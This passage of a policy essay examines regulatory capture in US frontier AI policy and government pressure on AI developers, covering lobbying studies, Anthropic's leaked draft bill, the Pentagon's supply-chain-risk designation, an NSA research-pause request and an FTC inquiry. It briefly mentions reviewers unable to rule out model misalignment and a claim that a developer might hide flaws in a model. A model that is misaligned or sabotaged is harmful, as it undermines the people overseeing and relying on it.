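Defining capture is the hardest part, because people disagree about what is good for the public. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the aims of laws passed by Congress and upheld by courts could define the public interest. This works for an agency that neglects its statute, but not for frontier AI, which has no federal statute yet.

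Some famous cases fail the test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to fight the new railway commission, because it would come to share the railways' view. The letter shows only what Olney expected, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof of capture. In 1927 federal regulators refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasters, which protected existing stations from competition. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to Moss and Carpenter's book, cites a study that found no evidence of improper pressure from the stations. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also wanted this decision.

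Capture also comes in degrees. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its ordinary costs, and C what the public loses because the industry has influenced it. The public is still better off with the regulation than without it if

B − K − C > 0

Moss and Carpenter call this weak capture. If C is large enough to make the total negative, the capture is strong, and abolishing or replacing the regulation would be better. With B = 100 and K = 40, the public comes out 30 ahead if it loses 30 to industry influence, and 10 behind if it loses 70. Moss and Carpenter think weak capture is common and strong capture rare. If they are right, evidence that developers have influenced an AI law is usually a reason to repair the law rather than do without one.

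### What policy experts saw in 2024

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February of that year. Most of the interviewees worked in American government, universities and think tanks. The researchers did not approach anyone who was then working for a company developing general-purpose models. They asked what capture of US AI policy would look like and how companies were trying to influence it.

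Most of the experts feared that the industry's influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors.

| How companies influence policy | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: deciding which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture: shaping research through money and computing power | 10 |
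| Information management: withholding or selecting facts | 9 |
| Status: officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture: shaping press coverage | 7 |

Agenda-setting can look like public service. The experts' examples included Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the voluntary commitments that companies made at the White House in 2023, which some of them thought were setting the terms for later laws. California's SB 53 later required large developers to write and follow similar frameworks. The similarity alone does not show whether the companies had chosen the law's contents in advance or legislators had recognised a sensible practice and made it compulsory.

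Most of the experts did not believe companies had already captured American AI policy, although many worried about the companies' influence. Wei and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that they had. The interviews are nearly three years old, however. One expert said developers were not yet seeking protection from competitors because they had yet to turn AI into a successful business. That is no longer true of a company with quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion.

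### What a hundred news articles contain

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, bribery, hyping technology and ignoring existing laws, and searched 100 press articles for signs of them. They picked 25 articles at random from a collection experts had gathered, and 75 from Reuters coverage around three global AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

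Two researchers read each article separately and noted which mechanisms it described. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, had some in common for 44 and had none in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped the labels they could not agree on. This left 249 instances of the mechanisms, and 11 articles with none. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and knowledge, and what the researchers call "elusion of law", mainly breaking or stretching the law on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. Almost half of the articles also contained an argument for the industry's position, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

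The count depends heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but 3% of those from Reuters. A higher figure is expected from the experts' collection because they had gathered articles about capture, and Reuters may report laws and summits more readily than routine lobbying. The early disagreements between readers also suggest that another team could have reached quite a different total.

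A larger problem is that many of the 249 instances would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. A company that breaks copyright law has not necessarily captured the people who enforce it. A chief executive who exaggerates what a model can do may or may not influence a minister. Birhane and colleagues say that their results do not show whether any mechanism changed a regulation, but they still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which their count alone cannot support.

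Interviews and press reports record only what outsiders noticed, so they miss influence that companies kept quiet. They also cannot show what the rules would have been without the companies. Better evidence would come from successive drafts of a law, dated records of who met whom, and similar laws on which the industry had less influence. New York's RAISE Act is a promising case. The governor weakened it while an industry-funded group attacked one of its sponsors, but calling that capture would still require showing that the industry's pressure caused the change, rather than just a wish to match California's law.

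### Lobbying, elections and jobs

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and companies or their associations had hired 85% of them, according to figures cited by Wei and colleagues. OpenAI reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic also reported about $3 million, up from $720,000. Meta reported about $26 million, though it lobbies on many subjects besides AI. These filings leave out advertising, campaign donations and most grants to think tanks.

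Developers and their investors have put much more money into elections. The table covers the main political groups formed before the November 2026 midterm elections. The sums date from early in the campaign, so the final totals may be much higher.

| Group | Main backers | Money | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others | $125 million raised in 2025 | Light national rules in place of state laws |
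| Meta's own committees | Meta | $65 million planned by February 2026 | State politicians who favour the AI industry |
| Public First Action | Anthropic and others | $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026 | Candidates who support AI safeguards |

Stigler's theory works best when an industry is united. One AI developer was funding candidates who favour more regulation, while a founder of its closest rival backed a group that favours less. This division should make it harder for the industry as a whole to get the rules it wants. It offers less protection where the developers agree, such as in preferring one national law to fifty state laws.

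People also move between governments and developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the federal AI Safety Institute (now CAISI, which tests models), joined Anthropic in 2025. Paul Christiano worked on safety at the same institute before he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In Britain, the former prime minister Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, and the former chancellor George Osborne took a job at OpenAI. Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent moves of this kind in the articles they reviewed, six of them in the United States. In four of the ten, officials held shares in a company with an interest in their decisions.

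Two of Wei and colleagues' experts independently brought up Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. He was known as a critic of the technology industry, but after leaving government he co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have helped it. The lobbying was at most partly successful. The Act as passed still covers general-purpose models, though it puts lighter duties on many open ones.

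A change of job does not show that anyone made a biased decision. Kelly and Christiano have rare expertise in testing models, which both governments and companies need. But an official who hopes to work for a developer may avoid offending it while still in government, and outsiders can rarely see that happen.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill is an unusually good test case because the public could compare what the company had asked for in private with what its chief executive had proposed in public four months earlier.

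Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill's main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. According to BagheeraAltered's *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (2026), a federal judge would hold the power to halt a model, and the bill would override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

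| | Amodei's proposal, June 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Private evaluators that register with the government |
| Which dangers can justify a block | Hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds these up | Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control |
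| How serious the risk must be | Unacceptable | Foreseeable and imminent, with over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
| Who decides | The government | A federal judge |

The draft's requirement that a danger be "imminent" may matter more than its casualty figures. In aviation, which Amodei takes as his example for regulating AI, the maker has to show that a design is safe, whereas under the draft the government would have to show that a model is about to cause a disaster. METR's October reviewers thought that Anthropic's evidence could not confidently rule out misalignment. An aviation regulator could refuse approval over that kind of doubt, but a judge applying the draft could not stop the model, because the doubt would not prove that a disaster was imminent.

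Safety advocates objected to the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act already before the House. He argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today and could prevent stronger regulation later. The first effect is possible even though there is no federal licensing law to weaken, because officials had already used export controls to make Anthropic disable a model, and a law that set out the only grounds for blocking one could remove such options.

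Anthropic had to defend its leaked draft bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*. The company conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, also said the draft did not include everything the company would like to see in law. He said congressional offices had asked what Anthropic's published proposals would look like as a bill, and that some of its newer ideas, such as slowing the pace of development, were not ready to put into legal language.

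Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that this dealt with details and missed the main complaint. A company that circulates a bill tells legislators what it would settle for, and they may treat that as the starting point. If the developer best known for its concern about safety asks for little, a senator who wants more will look extreme. This is agenda-setting, the channel that the experts in Wei and colleagues' study named most often.

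Parts of the draft are defensible. A judge would protect developers from an administration that wanted to punish a company it disliked, and Amodei had asked for such safeguards in June. A narrow veto leaves more room for research autonomy. A modest bill might also pass where an ambitious one would fail. If the alternative is no federal law, registered evaluators and mandatory reports could be an improvement.

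Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the draft is an attempt to influence the law, not a case of capture. Critics can define the public interest, for instance by the standard Amodei himself set out in June, and the draft falls short of that standard in several ways. Anthropic did act, but Congress has not passed the bill, so policy has not changed. The evidence on intent is also mixed, because a company that wanted strong rules but doubted it could get them might have written something similar.

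If Congress dropped the FRONTIER Act and passed Anthropic's text, the case for capture would become much stronger. Investigators would then want to know whether Anthropic had changed legislators' minds, and whether anyone at the company had written that the weaker terms would protect its revenue. The capture might still be weak in Moss and Carpenter's sense. It would be strong if the public lost more from the overridden state laws and the high bar for blocking a model than it gained from the evaluators.

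### Rules too weak, or too heavy for newcomers

Some critics accuse developers of weakening rules to save money and time. Others accuse them of asking for demanding rules because only large companies can afford to follow them. Moss and Carpenter call the first corrosive capture and the second entry-barrier capture, and think corrosive capture has become the more common across American industry.

A rule that costs every developer the same amount could keep newcomers out. Suppose that complying with an AI law costs $20 million a year. At its revenue rate for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend 0.03% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. If the law applied only to companies with revenue above $500 million, as most of SB 53's duties do, the start-up would pay nothing and the smallest company covered would spend 4%. A developer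 that wanted to keep out rivals would therefore oppose exemptions for small companies, whereas one that wanted weak rules would ask for more exemptions, including some for itself.

| Evidence | If developers are weakening rules | If developers are shutting out rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Changes they request | Higher thresholds, smaller penalties, narrower powers | Fixed costs for everyone, few exemptions |
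| Who opposes the rule | Large developers | Small developers and those that publish their models |
| Required safeguards | No more than large developers already have, or less | Whatever large developers already have and small ones lack |
| After the rule takes effect | Large developers face few costs or delays | Fewer companies enter, and large developers can charge more |

None of these signs is enough alone to show capture. Good rules can also drive out small companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Established drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective more easily than small innovators can, and many small American banks closed after the financial reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer. A fall in the number of AI companies after a new law would not show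 that the survivors had designed the law to drive out competitors.

For frontier AI, the available evidence better supports the charge that developers weaken rules than the charge that they use rules to keep out competitors. Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study expected developers to weaken rules, and one thought barriers to entry were irrelevant to companies that already face "billion-dollar training runs". *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which opposes a central regulator, observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. The published terms of Anthropic's draft limit what the government can do to a large developer, which helps Anthropic whether or not it has rivals.

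Both charges can still be true of one company. An expert who had worked in Congress told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require exactly what it already does, which would spare it any new expense while its competitors have to catch up. The most useful comparison is therefore between a proposed rule and what the company already does. A developer that supports a rule requiring it to do something new and expensive is harder to accuse of either kind of capture.

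### Regulators need what developers know

Wei and colleagues regard some industry influence as inevitable and desirable, because officials who never talk to developers will write rules about systems they do not understand. One of their interviewees described a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime, and who gave Congress helpful information mixed with points that suited the company.

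According to Moss and Carpenter, the political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that when a subject is complicated enough, even an honest regulator has to rely on the industry for information, so its decisions will tend to favour the industry. The public may still do better with that regulator than with a ban or no regulation. An AI agency that usually agreed with developers might therefore be captured, poorly informed, or right.

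The same dependence makes capture easier. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, and that AI experts often work for dominant companies with a stake in the answer. Even without lies or bribes, officials who hear about AI mainly from developers may come to share the developers' view of which risks are serious, and sincerely believe that they are serving the public. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. It is especially hard to prove under Carpenter and Moss's test, because it leaves no record of a deal and the industry may believe what it says.

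### Making regulators harder to capture

The most direct remedy is to give governments their own technical staff. These staff would still need information from developers, but they could repeat a test, ask for missing results and notice when a company had chosen a flattering measure. Two hundred specialists at $500,000 each, including computing, would cost $100 million a year, about 0.14% of what Anthropic has to pay, mostly for computing, in the year from September 2026. Money may not be the main obstacle, since a developer can offer shares and access to the newest models as well as a salary. Wei and colleagues also recommend public computing facilities, which would let academics study large models without asking a company for help.

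Some governments let companies fill gaps in technical expertise. Technology companies have helped to pay for technical advisers in Congress, and one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that having more technical staff sometimes made offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. That may be because the advisers spotted bad ideas or because they shared their sponsors' views, a doubt that public funding would remove.

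*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a tax on the AI sector that would, among other things, provide steady funding for oversight. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise about $67 million a year from Anthropic alone at its current rate of revenue. However, an agency whose budget grows with the industry's sales has a reason to want higher sales. American drug companies pay fees that fund much of the review of new drugs, and the regulator negotiates with them before Congress renews the fees every five years. AI developers would have less to bargain with if the law fixed the formula and the money went through the treasury.

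Disclosure would be an easier safeguard against capture. Congress could require companies to publish any draft legislation they give to its members, so that the public would not have to wait for a leak. Anthropic promised to rewrite part of its bill within days of publication, which suggests that openness can change what a company asks for. Most of Wei and colleagues' experts doubted that transparency would be enough, and one expected that requiring disclosure of meetings with lobbyists would help only slightly. Disclosure would at least give researchers the dated drafts and meeting records they need to tell capture from ordinary persuasion.

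Cooling-off periods limit what officials can do for a company soon after they leave government. Senior American officials generally may not lobby their former department for a year, or two years if they held the highest posts, but they can advise a company behind the scenes as soon as they leave. Britain's watchdog told Sunak not to lobby the government for his new employers until two years after he left office, though it had no power to punish him if he did. Stricter rules would make it harder for regulators to recruit from the small number of experts in frontier AI. Many of the best will never apply if they must follow two years at a regulator with another two away from the field. A government could shorten the ban for junior staff and pay senior staff during theirs.

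Officials can also ask for opposing advice before they settle on a plan. One European expert told Wei and colleagues that the earliest stage of a law may matter most, because the first draft determines its shape. The expert added that powerful companies are often more involved then than anyone else. Moss and Carpenter's book suggests appointing a "devil's advocate" inside an agency to argue against the prevailing view. At an AI regulator, that person could prepare the case against each release the agency was about to allow, using the same evidence the developer supplied.

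## Do governments misuse their power over developers?

Officials who resist an industry's influence can still abuse their powers. The US government regulates AI developers, buys their models and investigates their conduct, so an official who wants a concession in one of these areas can threaten a developer in another. The strength of Thierer's warning about political control depends on how often officials do this.

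In 2024 the Supreme Court considered a threat of this kind in the insurance industry. The National Rifle Association, which campaigns for gun rights, alleged that New York's financial regulator had offered to treat insurers' unrelated offences leniently if they stopped doing business with the association. The court held unanimously that this, if true, would violate the constitutional right to free speech. The regulator could punish the insurers' offences, but she could not use that power to punish a group for its political views.

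### The two uses Anthropic refused

The Department of War (the Pentagon) has used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack people without a human decision. The department still cleared the company for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

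That autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The first objection is mainly a technical judgement, which a developer is well placed to make. The second is partly a view about what the law should allow, and Anthropic's knowledge of Claude gives it no special authority on that.

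Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either restriction and could not see how the department used Claude. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei to accept the department's terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger national security. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to the armed forces and the second that it is essential to them. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

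### The February order and the designation

On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk and barred any company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that he gave Anthropic six months to hand over its work to another provider. *Judge* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

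The department wrote down its reasons afterwards. On 2 March, the next working day, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Amodei, completed a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael told Amodei by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

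Hegseth relied on two laws, which is why two courts have been able to reach opposite results.

| | 2010 defence procurement law (Section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add a function or otherwise subvert a system | Much the same, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
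| Which court reviews it | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

### From the March injunction to the August decision

Anthropic filed challenges in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the older law. Semafor noted that the Pentagon still did not have to use Anthropic and could choose other suppliers.

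The appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The judges had not yet decided the case, but they sped it up because they thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. They called the legal questions "novel and difficult", according to the law firm Jones Walker.

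In her final decision on 27 August, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The two restrictions had been in place for two years, and nobody in the department had recorded a supply chain concern until the disagreement became public. When Trump and Hegseth acted, the day after Amodei's public refusal, they attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology. The government also argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever contract it signed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the department's terms would not have spared the company.

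Lin also found that the department should have heard Anthropic first, because a short conversation could have corrected its main mistake. Michael had feared that Anthropic could shut Claude down during an operation, but the company cannot reach a model once the department has installed it. During the lawsuit, the government dropped this claim and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws. Lin replied that the department tests each version and decides when to install it.

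The department had skipped other steps too. Hegseth was required to tell Congress which less drastic measures he had considered, but his letters mentioned none. The department's rules called for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. It used one by Michael instead, so the official who was trying to get Anthropic to sign a contract also assessed whether the company was dangerous.

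Lin concluded that the official reasons were a pretext. She cited Michael's email of 4 March and the government's talks with Anthropic in April about using its new Mythos model. Those talks would make little sense if officials expected sabotage. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his presidential powers, and she left the Pentagon free to end its contracts lawfully.

A week later, on 3 September, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He was right, because Lin had no jurisdiction over the designation under the 2018 law. But a contractor who read only his statement could easily have missed that she had struck down the other designation.

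### The September ruling

On 25 September the appeals court upheld the remaining designation, with Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao in the majority and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. On this reading, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks "manipulates" it to "deny" a function. The majority wrote that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

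The majority accepted that Anthropic has no remote off switch but did not find this decisive, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version and the department cannot use old versions for ever (judges quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). They also held that any failure to warn Anthropic beforehand had done no harm, because the company received the department's evidence on 19 March, replied to it and lost.

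Henderson thought the law covers deception and subversion, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She warned that the company that replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition could cover all these developers, and the Secretary would choose which to exclude.

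On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

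### The government's case

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law on surveillance or weapons, but neither can remove Amodei. If a private supplier can forbid a lawful operation, its ethics limit what a democracy's armed forces may do. The appeals court wrote that the president and the Secretary of War must balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Amodei himself accepts that the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions.

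Commanders also need to know in advance what their equipment will do. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. An Anthropic executive later questioned a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use, but an officer planning the next operation might still worry about a dispute halfway through it.

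This worry is more serious with AI than with a truck, because a developer's values affect how its model behaves and nobody can fully inspect the result. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the resulting uncertainty.

These are good reasons to buy from somebody else. They may also justify keeping Claude out of contractors' work on military systems, since Claude could still be used there after Anthropic's own contracts ended. But they do not justify making a company that sells boots to the army stop using Claude to answer customer emails. The government conceded in court that no statute authorised that part of Hegseth's order. Congress, which is also elected, had limited when the Secretary could use the label.

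The two courts also disagree about motive. The appeals court found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, while Lin found that the department would not have acted as it did without the public criticism. Hegseth had threatened the designation before Amodei's statement of 26 February, which supports the appeals court's finding, but newspapers were already covering the dispute by then. The refusal could plausibly explain the exclusion from military systems, but it is a poor explanation for banning Claude from agencies with no military role.

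Anthropic estimated that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the penalty was at least ten times the maximum value of its $200 million agreement. Another developer that thought a court had a 50% chance of stopping such measures in time would still expect to lose at least $1 billion by refusing, five times the agreement's maximum value. More than a hundred corporate customers had contacted Anthropic with worries by the time Lin issued the injunction, 27 days after the announcement.

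### The request to pause cryptography research

The Pentagon dispute is about how customers use a model, but in early December 2026 the government reportedly tried to influence research. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The New York Times reported the request, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

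The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

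| Decision | Who makes it now | Who would make it under the reported request |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the research continues | Each company | The NSA in effect, if the companies comply |
| Who works on it | Each company | The companies, within a small team that coordinates with the NSA |
| What to publish | Each company | Unclear, though the NSA would probably see results first |
| Whether to overrule a decision | Nobody outside, unless a law applies | No known route of appeal |

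The NSA has a serious argument for caution. Spies can store encrypted messages now and read them once somebody finds a weakness, so replacing the encryption later does not protect old messages. Replacement is also slow. In 2024 the US government published standards designed to resist quantum computers, and it aims to finish moving its own systems to such standards by 2035.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) points out that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

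Suppose that replacing a weak code takes five years and a hostile government will find the weakness on its own in three. If the companies publish the attack today, users are exposed for five years. If engineers start replacing the code today and keep the attack secret, users are exposed for two. If a pause delays the replacement by two years, they are exposed for four. But if nobody else would find the weakness for ten years, the pause exposes no one. The dispute depends partly on how soon others will make the same discovery and on whether engineers can replace a code without revealing what is wrong with it.

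History gives some support to both sides. In 1974 IBM's researchers knew of a powerful way to attack codes, and they kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. Two academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published the method in 1990. The secret had lasted about 16 years, but during that time other people had designed codes that the method could break. Others may rediscover such a secret much sooner now that several companies have models of similar ability.

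The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because a weakness that endangers the public can help it spy. It reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years. After somebody stole and leaked the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, attackers used it in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. The companies have an interest too, since a famous result brings them prestige and customers.

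An independent panel, rather than the NSA, could decide whether a research result is too dangerous to publish. Its members might include cryptographers with security clearance and engineers who maintain the codes. If the NSA persuaded them of the danger, they could delay publication for a fixed period and give written reasons for any extension. Researchers would still be free to study the subject, and the agency would have a chance to prevent a reckless disclosure.

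The NSA is part of the Department of War, which excluded Anthropic's products. The NSA may have asked politely, and there is no public evidence that it threatened either company. But after the events of February, a developer could reasonably wonder what would happen if it refused.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began that summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding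 Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The concern about model design is realistic. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. An order about deceptive safety claims could also affect what a developer builds, although the FTC would have to show that the developer had broken the law.

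This is mostly how accountability should work. Both companies had disclosed serious incidents, so the FTC had reason to ask whether their public claims about safety were true. If a company refuses a demand, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce it.

Governments can use ordinary powers for political purposes. The FTC's chair also helps lead the federal AI task force, and Trump's September threat against developers that slowed down included using regulatory powers. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog group, finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting.

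The available evidence does not suggest retaliation against AI developers. The inquiry began before the September calls for a slowdown, and it includes OpenAI, which had accepted a Pentagon deal. This assessment would change if an official offered to drop the inquiry in return for a company accepting a military contract or staying silent about AI risk. Such an offer would closely resemble the one the National Rifle Association alleged in New York.

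### Four questions about government pressure

Four questions help to separate these cases.

| | Pentagon's measures | NSA's reported request | FTC's inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a legal basis? | Yes for the exclusion under the 2018 law, on the current ruling; none for the ban on contractors' other business | A request needs none, but the NSA has cited no public order | Yes, consumer protection law |
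| Are reasons given? | Yes, but the formal ones came after the announcement | Not publicly | Yes, in general terms |
| Can a court review it? | Yes, and two courts have | Hardly, unless it becomes an order | Yes, if a company resists |
| Is the penalty proportionate to the aim? | Arguably for military systems, but not for the wider bans | No known penalty, though a pause is a broad remedy | No penalty yet |

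Accountability turns into retaliation when a government penalises a developer for speaking, or uses an unrelated power to make it give in. Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity is retaliation by this standard, and the government has not defended its legality. The exclusion from military systems is still in dispute. If the full appeals court upholds it, a developer that openly limits what its model may do for the Pentagon will risk the label even if nobody suspects it of bad faith.

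A government can begin to control research without penalizing anyone. A short delay before publication restricts a researcher only a little, but an agency that can stop a whole line of research by private request has much more control, and the public may never find out what it stopped. Courts cannot easily help, because a company that complies has no reason to sue, and outsiders who needed the research may not know that it existed.

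## How other expert institutions combine independence with accountability

Governments faced this problem long before AI, because other experts also make decisions that affect everybody and need protection from political pressure. Central banks are the best-known example. An elected government that sets interest rates is tempted to cut them before an election, since lower rates reduce unemployment sooner than they raise inflation. Many countries therefore let officials whom ministers cannot easily dismiss set rates, and expect those officials to explain their decisions.

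### Who sets the aim and who chooses the means

*How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) distinguishes two kinds of independence. A central bank has goal independence if it can choose its own aims, for example by deciding that steady output matters more than steady prices. It has instrument independence if it can choose how to pursue its aims, whoever set them. New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence, because a contract with the government fixed its goals but let it choose its methods. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a given rate would have neither.

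Debelle and Fischer concluded that elected bodies should set the aim, and that the bank should choose the means and answer for the results. A bank that is fighting inflation has to decide how fast to bring it down, and going faster usually means a deeper recession. In their model, the bank tries to make this sum as small as possible:

π² + μ(x − x*)²

where π is inflation, x is the economy's output, x* is the output the bank would like, and μ is how much it cares about output relative to inflation. Suppose a fast plan leaves inflation at 1 and output 3 below the target, while a slow plan leaves inflation at 2 and output 1 below. The fast plan scores 1 + 9μ and the slow plan 4 + μ, so the bank prefers the fast plan if μ is less than 0.375. A bank with μ = 0.2 would choose the fast plan, and a public with μ = 1 would want the slow one, even if they agreed on every forecast. Economists can predict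 what each plan would do, but their expertise does not tell them the right value of μ.

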